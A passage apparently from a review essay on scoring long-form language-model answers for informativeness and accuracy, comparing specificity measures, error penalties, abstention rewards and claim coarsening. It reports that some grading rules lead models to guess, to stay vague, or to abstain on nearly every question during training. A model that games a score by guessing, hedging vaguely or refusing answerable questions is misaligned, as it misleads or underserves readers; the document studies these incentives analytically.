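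Ning and colleagues' formula is the most lenient toward vagueness. A true but vague claim adds to recall whenever it has a weight, even if it covers no reference claim. Ning and colleagues don't explain what weight a claim gets if it matches nothing in the pyramid, so it is unclear how much recall a vague answer would get.

A strict rule also depends on how well the model applies it. Dejl and colleagues checked the output of their three methods by hand for 50 answers. The method that tests, pair by pair, whether one claim implies another was fully correct for 48% of the answers, and its errors often came from judging claims without their context. Comparing answers to questions was fully correct for 66%, and asking a model what was covered and what was missing was fully correct for 88%. None of these checks used deliberately vague answers, so they don't show how often a judge would accept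 "born in Europe" in place of "born in Lyon".

Even with a perfect judge, this scoring would encourage guessing. Suppose the list also contains the chemist's full date of birth, making 21 facts, and the writer of the detailed answer is certain of the year but only 60% sure of the day. If they add only the year, which covers nothing on the list, the answer scores 0.785. If they add the full date, it scores 0.790 on average. Stating the day gives a higher average score whenever the writer is more than about 48% sure of it, whereas under F1@K giving only the year would score better.

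## Measuring how much a claim says

Suppose a biography gives a chemist's birthplace as Europe, and she was born in Lyon. Factual precision gives the claim full credit, while strict matching against a list of reference facts gives it none. Partial credit requires a number for how informative the claim is. Some measures count the steps between a claim and its most specific form, and others count the possibilities it leaves open. Another uses only the claim's wording.

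### Steps on a ladder

The simplest method gives every coarser claim the same weight. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps, coarsens or omits each claim in a draft. A claim has a weight of 1 if the system keeps it as written, 0.6 if the system replaces it with a coarser version and 0 if the system omits it. Retained specificity is the average weight, and supported specificity is the same average with unsupported claims counted as 0. If the system keeps two of four claims, coarsens one and omits one, retained specificity is (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.65. If the evidence supports the coarser claim but only one of the two kept as written, supported specificity is (1 + 0 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0.40.

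These weights need no database and are easy to understand, but crude. "March 5, 1921" keeps 0.6 of its value whether it becomes "1921" or "the twentieth century". The weights also measure only how far a claim has moved from the draft, so a draft that was vague from the start loses nothing. Without edits, the vague biography of the chemist scores 1 for both retained and supported specificity, while the detailed one scores 1 and 0.80. Huang and colleagues warn that coarser claims could make a weak system look trustworthy "through vagueness alone" and recommend reporting both scores along with precision, but the vague biography would get a perfect score on all three.

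A ladder of reference answers solves this problem for short questions. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions, each with correct answers listed from fine to coarse. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. The scorer finds the most specific answer on the list that matches the model's reply. If that is answer number i, then

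informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1)).

The first answer on the list always scores 1, and λ sets how quickly scores fall for later answers. With λ = 0.5, Essex scores 0.61 and England 0.37. Yona and colleagues let the user choose λ. A reply that matches nothing on the list scores 0, so the true answer "Europe" would score the same as the false answer "Brazil".

The formula treats all steps as equal, although they can differ greatly in size. For "Who is August von Hayek's child?" the specific answer is "Friedrich Hayek" and the vaguer one is "an economist". Going from the name to the profession lowers the score as much as going from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex, even though "an economist" leaves far more possibilities open.

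The number of steps also depends on how the list was made. Yona and colleagues took existing questions, looked up short descriptions of the people and places in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model write the coarser answers. For the question of where Marcel Gaumont died, Paris was described only as the capital of France, but the model listed Paris, Île-de-France and France. Adding Île-de-France lowers the score for "France" from 0.61 to 0.37 when λ is 0.5.

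In a manual check of 124 questions, every listed answer was correct, but 6% of cases had a trivial answer, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer, and 9% had answers in the wrong order. The paper also notes that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything else about the person.

### Counting what a claim leaves open

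The other main approach measures the size of each step. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, count how many things of the same type a claim could describe. For the claim "Alan Turing was born in London", a language model writes two questions: how many people are there, and how many people were born in London? A second system turns these into database queries and runs them on Wikidata. If n is the number of people and c is the number who fit the claim, then

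I = 1 − log c / log n.

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 1 − log 20,313 / log 12,352,844, or about 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28. A claim that fits everyone, such as "is a person", scores 0, and one that fits only one person scores 1.

The logarithm makes the gap between London and England much wider than it would be under Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, the share of possibilities ruled out, which would give them 0.998 and 0.989. The measure I equals log(n/c) divided by log n, which is Skipper's measure of a guess's content, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Unlike a ladder, it also allows comparisons between claims on different subjects, such as a person's birthplace and their profession.

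The formula does not work if nothing fits the claim, because zero has no logarithm. For example, one of the sample biographies in Goren and colleagues' paper credits the film director George Cukor with *The Light of St. Mary*. If no such film exists, nobody directed it, and the claim needs a special rule.

Dates don't require a database, because the length of a period shows how much it leaves open. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, measure how far an answer narrows a starting range, compared with how far the most specific answer would narrow it:

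G = log(starting range / range left by the answer) / log(starting range / finest range).

They start from 1,000 years and treat a day, 1/365 of a year, as the finest range. The denominator is then log 365,000, or 5.56 in base 10. Naming the century narrows the range tenfold, so it scores log 10 / log 365,000 = 1/5.56 = 0.18. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a reader who already knows the century.

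| Answer | Years left open | Calculation | Score from 1,000 years | Score from 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 100 | 1 / 5.56 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Decade | 10 | 2 / 5.56 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Year | 1 | 3 / 5.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Month | 1/12 | 4.08 / 5.56 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Day | 1/365 | 5.56 / 5.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For places, Ellinger and Groh start with the 1,092 cities in their data on famous people's births and deaths. Naming the continent leaves about 307 possible cities on average and scores 0.18, naming the country leaves 32 and scores 0.51, and naming the region leaves about four and scores 0.80. Because the scores are based on these averages, every country scores the same, whether it has one city on the list or a hundred.

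A city and an exact day both score 1, although the day is one of 365,000 possibilities and the city is one of only 1,092. Identifying the day would take about 18.5 yes-or-no questions, and identifying the city about 10. So the scores can show which of two dates or two places is more informative, but not whether a date is more informative than a place.

### One claim on several scales

The table compares "born in London" with its coarser version, "born in England". The last column gives the credit for "born in England" as a share of the credit for "born in London".

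| Measure | London | England | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people ruled out | 0.998 | 0.989 | 99% |
| Reduced uncertainty, England as a region | 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Entity count | 0.39 | 0.28 | 70% |
| Answer ladder, one step, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 61% |
| Fixed weight | 1 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Reduced uncertainty, England as a country | 1 | 0.51 | 51% |

The choice of measure matters because the share kept largely determines how sure a writer should be of London before naming it. How the database classifies a place can matter just as much. Ellinger and Groh's measure gives England 0.51 if the database classifies it as a country, but 0.80 if it classifies it as a region of the United Kingdom.

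The measures differ more as the claim becomes vaguer. If the answer says only "born in Europe", the fixed weight is still 0.60, the score for a third step on the ladder is 0.37, and the score for reduced uncertainty is 0.18. Only the last score comes close to rating the claim as nearly uninformative.

### Equal chances and missing records

Both counting measures assume that every possibility is equally likely, as their makers acknowledge, so they give too much credit for easy guesses. If half the people in a set of questions were born in the twentieth century, naming that century should be worth one yes-or-no question. A measure that treats 1,000 possible birth years as equally likely makes it worth 3.3. Similarly, naming a city where many famous people were born earns the same credit as naming a small town, although the city is a much safer guess.

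The assumption also leaves out what the reader already knows. Someone who asks for a biography of a French chemist learns almost nothing from the claims that she was French and a scientist. The entity count still counts both claims as informative, because it compares her with all people. Goren and colleagues deliberately have the model use broad categories such as "people" rather than "French artists". This makes the scores easier to compare, but they then measure how much a reader would learn from a claim if they knew only that its subject was a person.

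Gaps in Wikidata also distort the scores. Its 12 million people are a small and unusual fraction of everyone who has lived. If it recorded only half of the London births among them, the true count would be 40,626, and "born in London" would score 0.35 instead of 0.39. Claims about poorly documented places therefore look more informative than they are, but the logarithm keeps the effect fairly small. The score also depends on the total number of people. If the same share of eight billion people were born in London, the claim would score only 0.28. "Born in England" would still earn 70% as much credit as "born in London", since both scores have the same denominator.

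Goren and colleagues compared the Wikidata scores with scores based on counts estimated by an AI agent with web access for 500 claims, and by a person for 100 of those claims. The Wikidata scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the agent's scores and 0.80 with the person's. About half were within 0.05 of the other score, but the average difference was 0.135 for the agent and 0.113 for the person, which is about as large as the difference in score between London and England. Errors may partly cancel when two claims are on the same ladder, but the score for a single claim is only a rough estimate.

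The agent's scores and the person's had a correlation of 0.9998. Independent estimates of such uncertain numbers would hardly ever match so closely, so the agent and the person probably relied on the same published figures. If so, the person's scores add little to the agent's.

Incomplete records can also cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Ellinger and Groh verify dates only to the precision recorded in Wikidata. If Wikidata records only the year, they count a full date as wrong even if it is right. They expect this to be uncommon, but they didn't check how complete the records are.

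### Judging the wording alone

Most sentences in a long answer can't be ranked by how precisely they give a date or place, so *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) estimates specificity from the text itself. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more specific wording. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Changing "San Diego" to "California" raises the score to 40, and changing it to "the United States" raises it to 55. Replacing "Tony Hawk" with "a skateboarder" raises the score to 75.

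Granuscore uses a language model trained to place general concepts near the center of a mathematical space and specific ones further out. For each noun phrase, it measures the distance from the center and compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference items. A second model, trained on GRANOLA-EQ, turns these measurements into a score for the phrase. A sentence's score is the average of its phrase scores, and a longer text's score is the average of the lowest 80% of its sentence scores.

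On GRANOLA-EQ answers not used in training, Granuscore correctly ordered 89% of pairs from the same ladder and 84% of pairs from anywhere in the set. Distance from the center alone achieved 88% and 81%. These figures mostly show agreement with ladders that a language model wrote. The ladders also place the same word at different levels, because the right level depends on the question. "England" appears 487 times, at every level from finest to coarsest. Granuscore doesn't take the question as input, so it can only learn a word's average level.

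Ellinger and colleagues also tested Granuscore on 978 scientific papers, expecting introductions to be more general than related work sections. Granuscore rated the introduction as more general in 69% of the papers. But the researchers had tried dozens of ways to average the scores and chose the one that did best on this same test, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

They also compared Granuscore with people's ratings of how specific whole sentences were in movie reviews, tweets, Yelp reviews and news. Sentence length alone explained 24% to 52% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the type of text, and adding Granuscore explained another 4 to 12 percentage points. But these ratings also reflect how much information a sentence contains, so the test was indirect.

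Ellinger and Groh later ran a more direct test, in which two people judged which answer in each of 200 pairs was finer-grained. The judges agreed on 68% of the pairs and settled the rest by discussion. Ellinger and Groh then compared automatic measures with the final verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 162 pairs that the judges could rank, Granuscore had a kappa of 0.26. Counting words did better, at 0.38, and a combination of the two reached 0.48.

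Longer answers often contain finer detail, which would explain why word count helps. But word count is a poor basis for a score meant to discourage padding. A language model that compared the answers directly reached 0.62 on all 200 pairs, so it is the better choice when there is no ladder or database.

### Why contents cannot simply be added

Goren and colleagues calculate a long answer's total score by removing duplicate claims and adding up the scores of the rest. Retained information is the total for the edited text divided by the total for the original.

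Adding up the content of separate claims is more reasonable on a logarithmic scale, where the contents of unrelated claims add up exactly. In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's census, "a is female" and "b is female" each rule out half the possibilities but together rule out only three quarters. On a logarithmic scale, each counts as the answer to one yes-or-no question, and together they count as the answers to two.

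Claims in a biography are usually related, however, so adding their scores can count the same information twice. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, but the second adds nothing to the first. If both remain after duplicates are removed, the total is 0.67 instead of 0.39. The way a sentence is split into claims can cause the same error. Wanner and colleagues' five claims about Song Kang-ho include his birth in Gongju, his birth in South Korea and the fact that Gongju is in South Korea, so a simple sum counts the country more than once. The first and third claims together imply the second, but Core misses this because it compares claims in pairs and neither implies the second alone.

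Partial overlap between claims is harder to remove. Most people born in London are British, so "is British" adds little to "born in London", although neither claim implies the other. Other pairs of claims provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone, because few people fit both.

Scoring a biography by how few people fit all its claims at once stops working after a few claims. About one person in 608 on Wikidata was born in London, and three unrelated claims that rare would usually be enough to single out one person among 12 million. Any further claim would add nothing to the score, even if it described the discovery that made the person famous. Adding the claims' separate scores has the opposite problem of giving too much credit. Those three claims would total 1.18, more than the score of 1 for a claim that identifies someone by itself.

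Entity counts measure how well a description identifies someone, but a reader who asks for a biography by name usually knows whom they mean and wants to learn about the person's life. How rare a detail is among other people is only a proxy for how uncertain the reader was about it. Adding the scores is probably the better compromise, provided that claims implied by other claims are removed first.

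The total also includes false claims. Deleting an invented film from Cukor's biography lowers retained information as much as deleting a real, equally specific one. Huang and colleagues' supported specificity avoids this because it gives unsupported claims no credit. A metric could combine entity counts with verdicts on truth in the same way.

Granuscore uses averaging to avoid double counting, so it doesn't measure how much a text covers. Ellinger and colleagues point out that "The skateboarder won the competition" gains information when the writer adds "and set a new record", although the level of detail stays the same. A biography with three claims can score as well as one with 20. Padding an answer with the names of irrelevant cities might even raise its score.

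### Rare details that matter little

All of these measures can give a lot of credit to details that few readers want. In Ellinger and Groh's table, going from the year of birth to the exact day adds 0.46, nearly as much as the 0.54 for the year. Most readers of a biography would care far more about the year than the day. With entity counts, a claim that fits only one person scores 1, whether it describes a famous discovery or a locker number. Treanor's account of truth likewise gave a lot of credit to telephone directories.

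Yona and colleagues faced this problem when they chose coarser answers. In one of their examples, the answer is the poet Michael Madhusudan Dutta, and Wikidata could in principle supply his shoe size as well as his nationality and profession. They used Wikidata's short descriptions instead, because these usually contain the facts people consider important. This kept irrelevant details out of the coarser answers, but it works only where someone has already written a good description.

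A more direct solution is to weight details by kind. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates answers for people who plan for natural hazards. Several language models check whether the sources support the details in each claim. The type of hazard has a weight of 0.6, the location 0.2, and the timeline and intensity 0.1 each. These weights reflect what matters to the decision, so a precise date can't make up for the wrong hazard.

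But the way they combine the weights rewards leaving out details. They average the verdicts for each kind of detail over the claims that mention it, and if no claim mentions a kind, they leave that kind out of the calculation. An answer that names the right hazard and nothing else scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. An answer that gives all four kinds of detail and gets everything right except half of its locations scores 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9. Counting a missing detail as 0 would reverse the order, with 0.6 for the first answer and 0.9 for the second.

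A metric could also multiply its measure of content by weights of this kind, so that the year in a birth date would count for more than the day, and a discovery would count for more than either. Experts can set such weights in advance for hazard planning, but they can hardly do so for biographies.

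## Which scores make vagueness pay

Once we measure how informative each claim is, a score can give credit for information and subtract a penalty for errors. The size of the penalty determines whether a model scores best by stating an uncertain detail, giving a less specific one or saying nothing.

Suppose a model can make a fine claim with content f and probability p of being true, or a coarser claim with content c and a higher probability r. A true claim earns its content, a false claim loses L (the error penalty), and silence earns zero. The fine claim is then worth pf − L(1 − p) on average, and the coarse claim rc − L(1 − r). So the fine claim is better than the coarse one when

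pf − rc > L(r − p),

and better than silence when

pf > L(1 − p).

The left side of the first condition is the expected gain in content from adding the detail, and the right side is the extra risk of error times the penalty.

On Ellinger and Groh's scale for dates, a year has a content of 0.54 and an exact day has 1. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a chemist's birth year and has a probability p of being right about the day. With no penalty, giving the day scores better on average if p is above 0.95 × 0.54, or about 51%. With a penalty of L = 1, the gain in expected content, p − 0.513, must exceed the added chance of error, 0.95 − p, so the threshold rises to 73%.

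| L | The year beats silence above | The day beats silence above | The day beats the year above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 33% | 66% |
| 1 | 65% | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 85% | 75% | 84% |
| 9 | 94% | 90% | 91% |

With L = 1, a model that is 60% sure of the day would gain 0.20 on average over staying silent by stating the day, and 0.46 by giving only the year. Once L passes about 10, staying silent scores better on average than stating even a year that is 95% certain.

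Adding L to every score changes none of these comparisons. A true claim then scores its content plus L, silence scores L, and a false claim scores 0. The penalty therefore favors vague claims because it works like a flat bonus for not being wrong, however little information the claim contains. Without the penalty, giving the correct day scores 1.85 times as much as giving only the correct year. On the shifted scores, the ratio falls to 1.30 with L = 1 and to 1.05 with L = 9.

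The same penalty L for a wrong claim can be mild or harsh, depending on how the score measures content. Suppose a writer is certain that someone was born in England and fairly sure it was London. If "born in England" earns a fixed 0.6 and "born in London" earns 1, the writer should name London above 60% confidence with no penalty and above 80% with L = 1. If the score measures content by Wikidata entity counts, those thresholds rise to 70% and 92%. "Born in London" earns only 0.39 on that scale, so a penalty of 1 is about two and a half times what a correct answer earns.

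The thresholds for the day also depend on how the scorer splits claims. They treat a full date as one claim, so a wrong day also loses the credit for a correct year. If the year and the day count separately, with the day worth the remaining 0.46, a wrong day doesn't affect the credit for the year. Adding the day then raises the expected score at any confidence when L = 0, and at confidence above 68% when L = 1.

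Ellinger and Groh scored four models with a penalty of 1 on the birth and death dates of famous people. The smallest, LFM2.5-1.2B, got 14% of the dates right and averaged −0.74. The researchers then found which limit on detail would have given each model its best score. For the smallest model, this limit was the century, which raised its accuracy to 87% but its score only to 0.03, barely better than not answering. For the other three, it was the year. So with the same penalty, the best limit depends on how accurate the model is.

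### The four biographies with a penalty

The same score can rank the four biographies of the chemist. In this example, each true, relevant claim has a content of 0.4, or 0.1 in the vague biography, and filler scores 0. With L = 1, the detailed biography gains 6.4 for its 16 true claims and loses 4 for its errors, for a total of 2.4.

| Answer | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 1.5 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
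| Detailed | 6.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −5.6 |
| Vague | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Short | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Padded | 4.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −7.2 |
| Mixed (expected) | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

With L = 1, the detailed answer ranks first of the original four, as most readers would want. Above L = 1.1, the vague answer scores higher than the detailed one, and above L = 1.6, so does giving no answer. A harsh penalty can therefore be enough to favor vague answers over detailed ones, even in a score that gives vague claims little credit.

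The last row shows the effect of deciding claim by claim how specific to be. Suppose the writer of the detailed answer was 95% sure of 12 claims and 57.5% sure of the other eight, for an average of 16 true claims. The mixed answer keeps the first 12 and makes the other eight as coarse as those in the vague answer, so they are certain to be true. With L = 1 it scores about 4.8, twice as much as the detailed answer. It outscores the vague answer until L reaches 5.6. So a moderate penalty rewards making every claim vague mainly when a model can't tell which of its claims are doubtful.

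The ranking also depends on filler claims getting no credit. If each one received 0.4, the padded answer would score 10.4 with L = 1 and come first by a wide margin.

Dividing each total by the number of claims would change the ranking again. With L = 1, the short answer would average 0.40 per claim, the detailed one 0.12 and the vague one 0.10, so averaging would reward brevity.

Huang and colleagues do use an average to compare ways of editing the same drafts, where no method can gain by starting from fewer claims. They still give 1 for a claim as written and 0.6 for a coarser one, but now subtract 1 for an unsupported claim. They tested this score on GPT-5.4's answers to the LongFact prompts, where the evidence supported 92% of the claims. The unedited answers scored 0.846. A tuned editor that coarsened or removed doubtful claims raised this to 0.913. A more cautious editor left about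 half as many errors but removed more detail, and scored 0.852. The two editors' error rates were so close that a recalculation from the published figures puts the cautious editor ahead only if the penalty is above about 10.

### How the scores match the philosophers' rules

Factual precision scores an answer only on its truth. This corresponds to a boldness of q = 0 in Levi's rule and to J = 1 in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. Under all three, the safest answer is always among the best.

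The answer ladder of Yona and colleagues gives a wrong answer zero and multiplies the credit for a correct one by the same factor at each step toward vaguer answers. Dorst and Mandelkern also give a false guess zero. They value a true guess at J^s, where s is the share of possibilities it rules out, so its value falls by a constant factor whenever s falls by a constant amount. If every step on a ladder lowers s equally, the two rules can rank the answers on it identically. But silence scores 0 on the ladder, the same as an error, so it can never score higher than an answer. In Dorst and Mandelkern's formula it scores 1, because it counts as a true guess that rules out nothing.

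If Dorst and Mandelkern's formula is shifted so that silence scores 0, a true guess scores J^s − 1 and a false guess scores −1. This makes it a penalized score with L = 1, where J sets the reward for content. Raising J encourages bolder guesses, as does lowering L in a penalized score.

Levi's rule scores false claims differently. If silence is set to zero and scores are divided by q, a true claim scores its content and a false claim scores its content minus 1/q. With q = 1 and the contents from the date example, a wrong day scores 0 and a wrong year scores −0.46. A model that is 95% sure of the year should then give the day if it is more than 49% sure of the day, compared with 73% under a fixed penalty of 1. The fixed penalty is therefore better for discouraging false precision.

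### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks use much simpler scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading is a major reason why models still make things up. A correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, including "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

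"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The birthday is in the autumn, but a grader who wants the exact date would give "sometime in autumn" no credit. Such grading discourages both vague answers and silence, so a model that doesn't know the date can score only by guessing.

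A lenient grader rewards vagueness instead. If any true answer counts as correct, "sometime in autumn" scores as high as the exact date and is far more likely to be true. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore reward either false precision or vagueness, depending on which answers the grader accepts.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for an error. They would instruct it to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to 3, and 90% to 9. This is the condition for an answer to score higher than silence, with f = 1.

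In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It reduced errors but also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging it by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it also helped the other three models.

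The stated penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A threshold works only if a model's confidence is accurate, and choosing between stating a day and stating a year also requires accurate confidence. A model that is 90% confident of the day but right only 60% of the time will state it and lose points on average. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by also rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately.

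### What a confidence threshold leaves out

A threshold of this kind compares answering only with not answering. Kalai and colleagues describe the ideal response as the most useful one that the model believes with at least the required confidence. With a threshold of 50%, a model that is 60% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year would give the day. But if the score gives partial credit for the year, the year is the better answer until the model is 73% sure of the day. For the model to choose the right level of detail, the instructions would also have to state how much credit a less specific answer gets.

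Kalai and colleagues suggest that their framework could treat a long answer, such as a biography, as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, although they think it would be more natural to count the falsehoods. Applying a threshold to whole answers under the one-falsehood rule would encourage models to write little, or only what is almost certain, as would the single-error rule of Jacovi and colleagues.

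They acknowledge that dividing answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is too simple, and that a model can also express doubt by hedging or omitting details. In the later paper, they call the division deliberately simple.

### Rewards with three outcomes

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, has a separate category for answers that lack detail. It gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining or for an accurate answer at the wrong level of detail. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" scores 0. A vague answer therefore scores the same as abstaining, and a model that is more than 50% sure of the exact figure gets a higher expected score by giving it.

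A second measure in the same benchmark, the hallucination rate, is more lenient toward vague answers. It is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model didn't get fully right, so replacing a wrong answer with a vague one always lowers it. A model that answered every question vaguely would have a hallucination rate of zero and a main score of zero, which would have placed it fourth on the main score among the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues make this point about a model that always abstains, though no tested model came close to that.

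*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the values 1, 0 and −1 as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and shifts toward those that score higher. After this training on questions that came with web pages, Llama-3.1-8B's share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its share of correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training with a right-or-wrong reward instead produced more correct answers (60.3%) but twice as many wrong ones (39.5%), and the model almost stopped abstaining.

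They also tried giving abstention a reward of −0.5 or 0.5 instead of 0. A wrong answer still scored −1, so answering was worthwhile above 25% confidence with the −0.5 reward, 50% with the neutral reward and 75% with the 0.5 reward. The neutral reward gave the best result on their truthfulness score, but that score also subtracts 1 for each error. If it had subtracted 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would have come first, at 0.03 against −0.02. So the comparison doesn't show that a neutral reward is best for readers to whom errors matter more.

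Whether such a reward deters vagueness depends on how the judge grades vague answers. Wei and colleagues tell their judge that an answer that doesn't exactly match the reference should probably get 0, and that a number must match almost exactly. A true but vague answer would then usually count as wrong and lose a point, so it would score worse than not answering. This removes the incentive to be vague, but it also punishes a model for giving only a year when that is all it knows.

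If the check used in training is too strict, a model can learn to abstain on almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based check, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and practically none correctly, and it abstained on nearly all the rest. The rules probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, which made abstaining the safest choice.

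A judge that is too lenient creates the opposite problem, because vague answers can escape the error penalty. A three-way reward deters wrong guesses however the judge treats vague answers, but it deters vagueness only if the judge counts those answers as wrong. If the judge counts them as abstentions, a vague answer scores the same as declining to answer, and if it counts them as correct, vagueness is the best strategy.

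In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that fixed three-way rewards can make models abstain too much. Early in training, many of the sets of sampled answers from which a model could learn about abstaining contained only errors and abstentions, so abstaining always earned the higher reward. Their method penalizes abstaining as much as an error if at least one of the sampled answers to a question is correct. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave 42.7% correct answers and 16.7% wrong ones, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed reward. By these figures, their method is better if an error is less than about 1.5 times as bad as a correct answer is good. It also rewards some guessing, since a model may have found the correct answer only once in many attempts.

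### Who should set the penalty

The harm an error does depends on what the reader will do with the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up an acronym's meaning does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity. According to the later paper, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one.

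That ranking is not enough to discourage vagueness. Ellinger and Groh compared answers by a similar rule, preferring the more specific answer only when both were correct. They included a competitor that gave generic answers such as "an author". It won more often than it lost against all four models, before and after the researchers trained them to choose a suitable level of detail. Under this rule, a correct but nearly uninformative answer beats every error and abstention, and loses only to a more specific correct answer.

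The numbers assigned to the ranking can determine whether training appears to help. When Ellinger and Groh scored errors as zero, Ministral 3 3B's score on questions about places fell from 0.44 before training to 0.11 after it. When they subtracted 1 for each error, its score rose from −0.12 to 0.05. The trained model got much less credit for correct information but made far fewer errors, so its score improves only if the penalty for an error is more than about two thirds of the credit for naming the correct city.

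Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to base penalties on real harm, because the harm varies with the question, the use and the reader. They think a test with an arbitrary penalty is still fair if the question states the penalty. But they admit that people seldom specify a confidence threshold in their requests. A test with a stated penalty shows whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, but a model writing a biography must still infer how cautious its reader would want it to be.

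The reward for content needs the same attention as the penalty, because only their ratio matters. For a date, asking readers two questions would be enough to set both values. How sure should a writer be of the exact day before giving it rather than saying nothing? If the writer knows the year for certain, how sure should they be of the day before giving it instead of just the year? Answers of 50% and 80% imply L = 1 and a content of 0.6 for the year, while answers of 75% and 80% imply L = 3 and a content of 0.2.

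Readers will disagree about how much each kind of answer should count, so it would be unwise to let a developer choose the values and report only the resulting score. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 20.6% correct and 76.8% wrong answers, while GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% and 20.8%. o4-mini scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.08 of the credit for a correct one. Publishing the shares of specific, vague, missing and wrong answers would let readers apply their own values. Training is harder because a reward needs specific numbers, which developers would have to choose for each kind of use or state in the question.

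The table shows which behaviors each score discourages. "Partly" means the score penalizes the behavior, but an answer can still score higher overall because of it. A dash means the score applies to single short answers, where brevity and padding hardly arise.

| Score | Silence | Brevity | Vagueness | Padding | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | Depends on the rule for empty answers | No | No | No | Partly |
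| F1@K | Yes | Yes, up to K claims | No | No | Partly |
| Precision and recall with strict matching to a list of facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Right or wrong | Yes | – | Depends on the judge | – | No |
| Right, silent or wrong, with L = 1 | Above 50% confidence | – | Depends on the judge | – | Below 50% confidence |
| Answer ladder with errors at zero | Yes | – | Partly | – | Partly |
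| Total content minus penalties | If L is low | If L is low | If L is low | If filler earns nothing | If L is high |

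## Replacing uncertain details with coarser ones

A vague answer is sometimes the right one. Suppose we ask a model several times when Albert Einstein was born, and the day and month vary but the year is always 1879. Ellinger and Groh argue that the model should then answer "1879". A full date would be a guess, "I don't know" would omit the year the answers agree on, and "probably March 10, 1879" would not show which part of the date is uncertain.

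Giving slightly less detail can also prevent an expensive mistake. Goren and colleagues cite the February 2023 debut of Google's chatbot Bard, which said in a demonstration answer that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim was off by nearly two decades, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. If Bard had said only that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets, the claim would have been true and readers would still have learned something.

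In the chemist biography example, coarsening only the doubtful claims doubled the detailed answer's expected score when the error penalty was 1. To do this automatically, a system has to work out which claims are doubtful and how much detail to remove from each.

### Deleting doubtful claims

The simplest remedy for a doubtful claim is to delete it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) showed how to do this with a statistical guarantee. In their system, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and the system scores each claim by how many of these answers repeat it. The system drops every claim that scores below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a new text.

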